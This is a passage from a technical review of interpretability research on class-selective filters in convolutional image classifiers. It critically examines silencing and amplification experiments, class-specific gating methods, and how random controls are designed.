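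In support of this, they found that activations in the first group and the later layers were much more similar in the first few epochs than afterwards, and they infer that the network was almost linear at that stage. However, shortcuts could also produce this similarity by carrying activations forward largely unchanged, even if the rest of the network was strongly nonlinear. Ranadive and colleagues present their explanation as speculation, and they write in the abstract of their published paper that the mechanism is still unknown.

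The penalty may also have suppressed more than class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos computed the index separately for each batch of training images, and their batches averaged at least 20 images per class. Ranadive and colleagues used the same penalty with batches of 256 images drawn from 1,000 classes. If they also computed it for each batch, a typical batch would have included about 226 classes, nearly 200 of them with only one image. The penalty would then have discouraged strong responses to individual images, whatever their class. A network early in training might need such responses for reasons unrelated to class. Repeating the experiment with batches of many images from each of a few classes would test this.

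### Training filters to belong to a class

Some researchers deliberately train filters to respond to particular classes, because such filters are easier to interpret. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, did this with a *class-specific gate* after the last convolutional layer. The gate is a table with a number between 0 and 1 for each combination of filter and class. Training adjusts the table together with the network:

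1. In some epochs, the network multiplies each filter's output by its gate value for the image's true class. A filter with a value of 0 for "plane" is therefore silent on pictures of planes.
2. The loss in these epochs includes a penalty on large gate values, but every filter must keep a value of 1 for at least one class. This leaves most filters with one class or a few.
3. In the other epochs, the network trains normally, without the gate.
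4. After training, the network works without the gate, since it would need the true label to use it.

During the gated epochs, the output layer learns to recognise planes from the plane filters. During the ordinary epochs, those filters have to learn to respond to planes without the gate.

Liang and colleagues then removed the filters with gate values above 0.5 for "plane" from the gated network, which could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network still recognised them after losing the 10 per cent of its filters most active for planes. Both networks had the same task, so the gated network's dependence on its plane filters came from its training.

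Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, fixed in advance which feature maps belong to each class. Their network for CIFAR-10 ends with 200 feature maps, and each class's score is the average of its own 20 maps. They say the changing assignments in Liang and colleagues' gate make training harder.

In *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel–Class Assignment*, Ghader, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2026) assigned filters to classes in every layer. Each layer makes its own prediction using a learned table of filters and classes, and trains on its own errors. Error signals don't pass back from later layers, as they do in ordinary training with backpropagation. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) also trains without backpropagation, but permanently assigns every filter in every learned layer to one class.

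The table compares the accuracy of the first three methods with that of more conventional networks. Farvardin and Chapman compare their network with a version that has an ordinary output layer, and Ghader and colleagues compare theirs with networks trained with backpropagation.

| Method | Dataset | Class-specific | Comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues (last layer) | CIFAR-10 | 91.92% | 91.69% | +0.2 |
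| | ImageNet | 67.84% | 69.76% | −1.9 |
| | Six animals from PASCAL VOC | 85.18% | 84.47% | +0.7 |
| Farvardin and Chapman (last layer) | CIFAR-10 | 93.13% | 93.80% | −0.7 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 77.03% | 75.32% | +1.7 |
| | 100 ImageNet classes | 81.78% | 77.50% | +4.3 |
| Ghader and colleagues (every layer) | CIFAR-10 | 89.37% | 94.03% | −4.7 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 63.52% | 70.70% | −7.2 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 49.87% | 61.8% | −11.9 |

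Liang and colleagues' method lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 1.9 points, although they write that it does not sacrifice accuracy. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 and PASCAL VOC by only 23 and 12 test images, so both gains could easily be due to chance. The loss on ImageNet may come from a shortage of filters. The last layer had 512 filters for 1,000 classes, and the gate values for each filter added up to about 1.6, or about 0.8 filters per class on average. On CIFAR-10 there were 64 filters for ten classes.

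Farvardin and Chapman's gains are larger, but they trained these networks without momentum or weight decay, two standard training aids. ResNets trained with both were 1 to 2 points more accurate than the class-specific network. Fixed groups may therefore help partly by limiting overfitting, as weight decay would have done.

The networks that Ghader and colleagues compare also differ in how they were trained, so the large losses in accuracy do not show how much class-specific filters reduce it. A fairer comparison is with an earlier method that also avoids backpropagation but permanently assigns each filter to one class. It scored 86.22 per cent on CIFAR-10, about 3 points less than Ghader and colleagues' learned assignment, which lets classes share filters. Sharing does not explain all of this difference, because their method also combines the layers' predictions differently.

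### Whether the results conflict

Most of these results are compatible with those of Leavitt and Morcos. Even if selectivity is unnecessary, a network can do well with selective filters in its last layer, since the output layer needs class information anyway. But Leavitt and Morcos found that rewarding selectivity in only the last three layers immediately lowered accuracy in both ResNet18 and ResNet20. This seems to conflict with the small accuracy losses from the gate and the fixed groups.

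One possible explanation is that Leavitt and Morcos's reward does not require filters to cover all the classes. The reward is just as high if every filter prefers the same three classes, so only the cross-entropy term pushes the network to learn the others. The gate and the fixed groups make each class depend on its own filters, and they act on one layer instead of three. Liang and colleagues measured class specificity by mutual information, so it is unclear how much their method raised the selectivity index. Computing the index for gated networks would show whether their selectivity exceeds the level that Leavitt and Morcos found harmful.

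Leavitt and Morcos's claim that networks naturally learn about as much selectivity as they can without losing accuracy is therefore too broad. It holds for the selectivity reward they used in training, but other ways of making filters class-specific may reduce accuracy much less.

### When an analyst finds few selective filters

A network can be accurate with few selective filters, so finding few doesn't indicate a problem. ResNet20 was as accurate with a mean class selectivity index of about 0.09 as with 0.22. A layer with few selective filters can still carry class information in combinations of filters.

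The threshold for "few" depends on the network and the layer. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the mean index was 0.35 in the VGG-like network and 0.22 in ResNet20. In Ranadive and colleagues' ResNet-50, it ranged from 0.2–0.3 in the first two groups of layers to about 0.7 in the last. The analyst should therefore compare each layer with the same layer in other networks of the same design.

Meta AI, where Leavitt and Morcos did this work, concluded more broadly that if networks without "cat neurons" can recognise cats equally well, researchers should not try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons (Meta AI, 2020). This is sound advice about networks in general, but a particular network may still depend on its cat filter, just as the gated network depended on its plane filters.

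Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, advise turning an impression of a filter into a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. For example, if a network relies on a certain filter to recognise cats, silencing that filter should reduce accuracy on cats more than silencing other equally active filters. If it does not, the analyst should reject the hypothesis or test whether other filters supply the same information, even if the filter is highly selective for cats.

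## Amplifying and silencing the top-ranked filters of a CIFAR-10 network

Chouman and colleagues tested whether a network relies on its top-ranked filters by silencing them and, separately, amplifying them. Silencing the eight top filters for a class lowered accuracy on pictures of that class by 38.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for eight random filters. Multiplying the top filters' outputs by 30 to 70 switched the network's answer to the filters' class in 76.3 per cent of trials, compared with 6.7 per cent for random filters.

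The silencing and amplification experiments are described as tests of *necessity* and *sufficiency*. Filters are necessary for a class if the network fails to recognise it without them, and sufficient if amplifying them alone is enough to make the network predict that class. The silencing result is good evidence that the ranking finds filters the network uses. The amplification result is more dramatic but is weaker evidence of how the network classifies ordinary pictures.

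### The network and the strongest-class rule

The network has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 128 filters, 224 in total. Batch normalisation, a ReLU and max pooling follow each layer, and two fully connected layers turn the last feature maps into ten class scores. The network classifies 84.66 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

Chouman and colleagues scored each filter from its class means over the 10,000 test images, using a version of the entropy over classes:

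s = 1 − H / log 10.

This score is 0 for a filter that responds equally to all ten classes and 1 for a filter that responds to only one. As printed, the formula gives one score per filter, but the experiments need a score for every combination of filter and class. The formula would also give at most 0.03 for filter 0 in the first layer, which responds only slightly more to automobiles than to frogs, but the paper lists 0.16. The ranking must have used some other score.

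Filter 81 in the third layer shows why a score for each class is not enough. It scores 0.92 for dog and 0.31 for cat. Suppose another filter responds most to cats, with a cat score of 0.25. Ranking by cat score would put filter 81 above it, although amplifying filter 81 helps "dog" more than "cat". Chouman and colleagues had this problem early on, when trying to change the network's classification from dog to cat sometimes made it more confident in "dog".

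Their solution was to consider a filter for a class only if that class is the filter's strongest:

F_c = {filters f for which s(f, c) is higher than for any other class}.

Filter 81 is then available for dog but not for cat.

### Amplification

In each trial, Chouman and colleagues took a picture of one class and tried to make the network classify it as another by multiplying the outputs of eight filters. The ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, and they tested each pair with multipliers of 30, 50 and 70, for 270 trials in total. A trial succeeded if the network's prediction switched to the target class and that class's probability rose by more than 0.1.

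| Filters amplified | Successes in 270 trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by selectivity, with the strongest-class rule | 206 | 76.3% |
| Ranked by selectivity only | 159 | 58.9% |
| Random | 18 | 6.7% |

The 270 trials use the same 90 pairs three times each, so they are not independent. Even if we count only 90 trials, the rule's 17.4-point advantage is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real.

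The results for individual pairs are less reliable. The paper reports that turning vehicles into animals worked 78 per cent of the time and the reverse 36 per cent. But its rates for the four categories average 54 per cent over the 90 pairs, while elsewhere it gives 72 per cent for the same amplification levels. It also reports that 25 pairs failed at every level, yet 72 of the 90 succeeded at 70-fold amplification, so at most 18 can have done so.

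Chouman and colleagues then searched for settings that would work on the 25 resistant pairs, including higher amplification, different pictures and repeated rounds, and found one for 23. Because the search stopped at the first success, it gives little evidence of how reliably the filters control the network's answer.

### Why a large multiplier is weak evidence

A filter can change the answer at 50 times its normal output even if it hardly matters at its normal output. Suppose that, on a picture of a cat, eight dog filters together add 0.2 to the dog score, and everything else in the network puts "cat" ahead by 5. If the scores are simple sums, amplification has this effect:

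| Multiplier | Added by the dog filters | Cat's remaining lead | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (silenced) | 0 | 5 | Cat |
| 1 (normal) | 0.2 | 4.8 | Cat |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | Cat |
| 30 | 6 | −1 | Dog |
| 70 | 14 | −9 | Dog |

The real network behaved somewhat like this. Its success rate rose from 44 per cent at 10-fold amplification to 73 per cent at 30-fold and 80 per cent at 70-fold.

Multiplication also has no effect on a filter that outputs zero. A filter that detects dogs perfectly and outputs zero for every other picture would fail every trial, because multiplying zero by 70 still gives zero. The test therefore works only with filters that respond at least a little to the wrong classes.

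The low rate for random filters could occur even if amplification simply overwhelmed the network, although Chouman and colleagues take it as a sign that this does not happen. If amplifying a random set made the network answer "ship" for every picture, that set would succeed on the nine pairs with ship as the target and fail on the other 81, a rate of 10 per cent. Runs with a single random seed scored between 0 and about 10 per cent, so random amplification may well have overwhelmed the network in some of them. Counting how often the answer changed to any class would settle this. The comparison does show that the top-ranked filters push the network towards the right class.

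The multipliers also take the filters far outside their normal range. Filter 0 has an average activation of 0.128 and a recorded maximum of 0.31. Amplifying it 30-fold raises the average to 3.8, and amplifying it 70-fold raises the average to 9.0, 29 times the recorded maximum. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) were concerned about experiments that multiply features by even smaller amounts, up to 15.

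Such values can activate what Grant and colleagues call *hidden pathways*, parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs. Suppose a unit in the next layer fires only when filter 0 averages more than 1. It never fires on an ordinary picture, but 30-fold amplification would make it fire on a typical one and could change the network's prediction. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which this happens. When they shifted an input of class B by the average difference between the two classes, the network classified it as A, but only because of a unit that no natural input of either class activates.

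Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in language models to test whether interventions would use them. On one task, when these pathways produced unusual activity in individual units, an intervention method trained on the altered models relied mainly on them for 81 to 100 per cent of its successes. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on such activity, so the problem may be rare in practice. But their main experiments used scaling factors of at most 5, and the problem may not be rare at factors of 30 to 70.

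Their method for detecting false successes would be easy to adapt to the CIFAR-10 network by amplifying the dog filters while keeping each of the 256 units in the first fully connected layer within its range on real dog pictures. If the network no longer predicted "dog", the original success depended on unnatural activity. Liu and Chen found this kind of check much less reliable when every unit stays within its range and only the combination is unnatural.

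A less drastic test of sufficiency would replace the eight filters' maps with the ones they produce on a real dog picture. Each filter would then have a realistic output, and filters that had been silent could contribute.

Melander and colleagues instead kept only the filters chosen for a class in a layer of ResNet-50 and removed the layer's others. The reduced network accurately classified only that class. But a network that always predicted that class would also be right about only that class, so this test needs a count of how often the network wrongly predicts it for images of other classes.

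### Silencing

In the silencing test, Chouman and colleagues took pictures that the network had classified correctly and set the outputs of the top eight filters for each picture's class to zero. Accuracy fell from 100 to 61.7 per cent. They report using 100 pictures per class in the text but 1,000 in a table. If the pictures came from the test set, 100 must be right, because that set has only 1,000 pictures per class and the network misclassifies 15 per cent of them.

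Silencing the filters gives stronger evidence than amplifying them because it tests the network on its ordinary task and changes the activations much less. Multiplying an output by 50 changes it by 49 times its original size, while silencing changes it by only its original size. Zero is also a common output after a ReLU, although eight dog filters would rarely all output zero on a picture of a dog.

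The ranking and the silencing test both used test images, which could bias the result, but the bias is probably small because each class mean covers 1,000 images. For filter 0, the automobile mean has a standard error of about 0.0014, much less than its lead of 0.012 over the next class. The researchers also didn't choose the filters by how much damage silencing them would do.

Silencing the three top-ranked filters caused a drop 11.2 points larger than silencing random filters did, and the difference grew to 25.3 points with five filters and 34.7 with eight. Chouman and colleagues conclude that groups of filters, not single ones, support each class. The network still recognised most of the pictures after losing all eight, so these filters were not strictly necessary for those pictures, and other filters must supply enough information to recognise them.

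The experiments do not show the effect on other classes. In the third layer, the selectivity profiles of cat and dog have a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 would mean that they are proportional. Silencing the dog filters may therefore harm recognition of cats almost as much as recognition of dogs. If so, "pet filters" would be a better name for them. The experiments also do not include silencing without the strongest-class rule. Only the amplification trials show that the rule helps, so it is unclear whether it finds filters that matter more on ordinary pictures.

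### The deer exception

For deer, the gap between top-ranked and random filters was only 4.7 percentage points. Chouman and colleagues point out that only 24 filters are selective for deer, compared with 29 to 57 for the other classes, and that the deer filters' scores are more even. The small number is an odd explanation, because eight filters are a third of deer's total and a smaller share of every other class's. The even scores are a more plausible explanation, because if the 24 filters are about equally selective, the top eight may matter no more than the other 16.

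Deer was nevertheless among the easiest classes to produce by amplification. Both results may occur because the network tends to predict "deer" when the evidence for other classes is weak or its activations are unusual. Silencing deer filters would then do little harm, and many kinds of disturbance would produce "deer". An analyst could check this by silencing the filters for the other nine classes and counting how many of the resulting errors are "deer".

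*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) reports a similar exception in networks that several parties had trained jointly on different data. For almost every CIFAR-10 class, removing the group of channels extracted for that class reduced accuracy on it to nearly zero. Birds were an exception in both network designs tested, which the paper attributes to backup pathways. Backup pathways might also explain the deer exception, but the paper chose its channels differently, so the two exceptions may have different causes.

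Testing more than one level of silencing could also help. *SALVE* (2025) gradually suppressed a learned feature for the class "church" in a convolutional network. Accuracy on churches stayed stable up to a point and then dropped sharply, while accuracy on other classes remained high. The threshold varied between classes. So even if silencing eight filters seems not to affect a class, silencing a few more could sharply reduce accuracy on it.

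### A fairer random control

Chouman and colleagues matched the random filters to the top-ranked ones only in number, and the two groups probably came from different layers. Their example for dog uses filters 81, 39 and 122. Filters 81 and 122 must be in the third layer, because the other layers have at most 64 filters each. If they drew the random filters evenly from the whole network, an average of 3.4 out of eight would come from the first two layers. Morcos and colleagues found that removing early filters tends to do more damage, so this mismatch could make the random filters look more important than ones drawn only from the third layer.

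The top-ranked filters may also be more active than the random ones, which would have the opposite effect, as in the audio experiment by Kawamura and colleagues. A fairer control would pair each dog filter with a filter from the same layer that is just as active on dog pictures but responds most to another class, such as horses. If silencing the horse filters lowered accuracy on dogs just as much, the drop from silencing the dog filters would be due to lost activity rather than their preference for dogs.

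Matching raw activity is still imperfect, because the scale of a filter's output is partly arbitrary. It is better to match the size of the change that reaches the next layer, which also depends on the outgoing weights. Singh and Krishna (2026) did this for a transformer that reconstructs radar images in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*. Replacing the activations of 64 neurons with their averages lowered the correlation between the reconstruction and the true scene by 0.042. Six control sets from the same layer, matched this way, changed the correlation by less than 0.002.

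The 64 neurons were chosen by their estimated effect on the output, not by selectivity. When noise degraded the images, restoring these neurons to their noise-free values recovered 44.1 per cent of the lost correlation. Restoring the 36 neurons most selective for the noise made the reconstruction slightly worse. The model is not a classifier, but the result is a good reason for any comparison to include filters ranked by their effect on the output.

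Chouman and colleagues used three random seeds, which is too few to judge a single class such as deer. Even if the top-ranked filters were no more important than random ones, they would do more damage than all three random sets one time in four. But nine of the ten classes showed a clear gap, so chance cannot explain the overall result.

*Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) compared removing selected channels with removing each of 500 random sets of 140 channels from the same layer. Removing the selected channels reduced the model's response to visual illusions by 43.8 per cent. Removing a random set reduced it by 4.7 per cent on average, but the effects of 95 per cent of the sets ranged from a 21.4 per cent increase to a 28.2 per cent reduction, so a baseline of only three random sets could have been misleading.

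Removing the lowest-ranked filters is also useful, because they should matter less than random ones if the ranking is informative. Comparing the top-ranked filters only with random ones does not test this. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranked channels by how strongly they focused on a cat's tail, then removed them from the top down, from the bottom up and at random. The highest-ranked channels had more influence on the classification.

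### How far one small network generalises

These CIFAR-10 results all come from one trained network. Repeating the experiment with ten different random starts would show whether the 38.3-point drop is typical and whether deer is always the exception. This would take little compute because the network is tiny by current standards.

Width is a more serious limitation. Eight filters are 6 per cent of this network's third layer but only 0.4 per cent of a layer with 2,048 filters. Casper and colleagues found that wider networks contain more units that can be removed without changing the answer, so silencing eight filters in a large network may do nothing. The analyst should silence a range of percentages instead of a fixed number.

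Residual networks make filters harder to silence, because the shortcut around each block carries a signal into the same channel. This affects efforts to make a network forget a class, for example after a request to delete data. *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* (2025) ranks convolutional filters by how much more strongly they respond to the unwanted class than to the others, then prunes the top ones. *UnAct* (2026) weakens selected channels in ResNet-18, but one round does not suppress them completely because of the shortcuts. An analyst who silences a filter inside the block could mistake the remaining signal for evidence that the network does not need the channel. Setting the channel to zero after the block adds the shortcut avoids this problem, but it also removes what earlier layers put there, so the damage no longer measures that filter's contribution alone.
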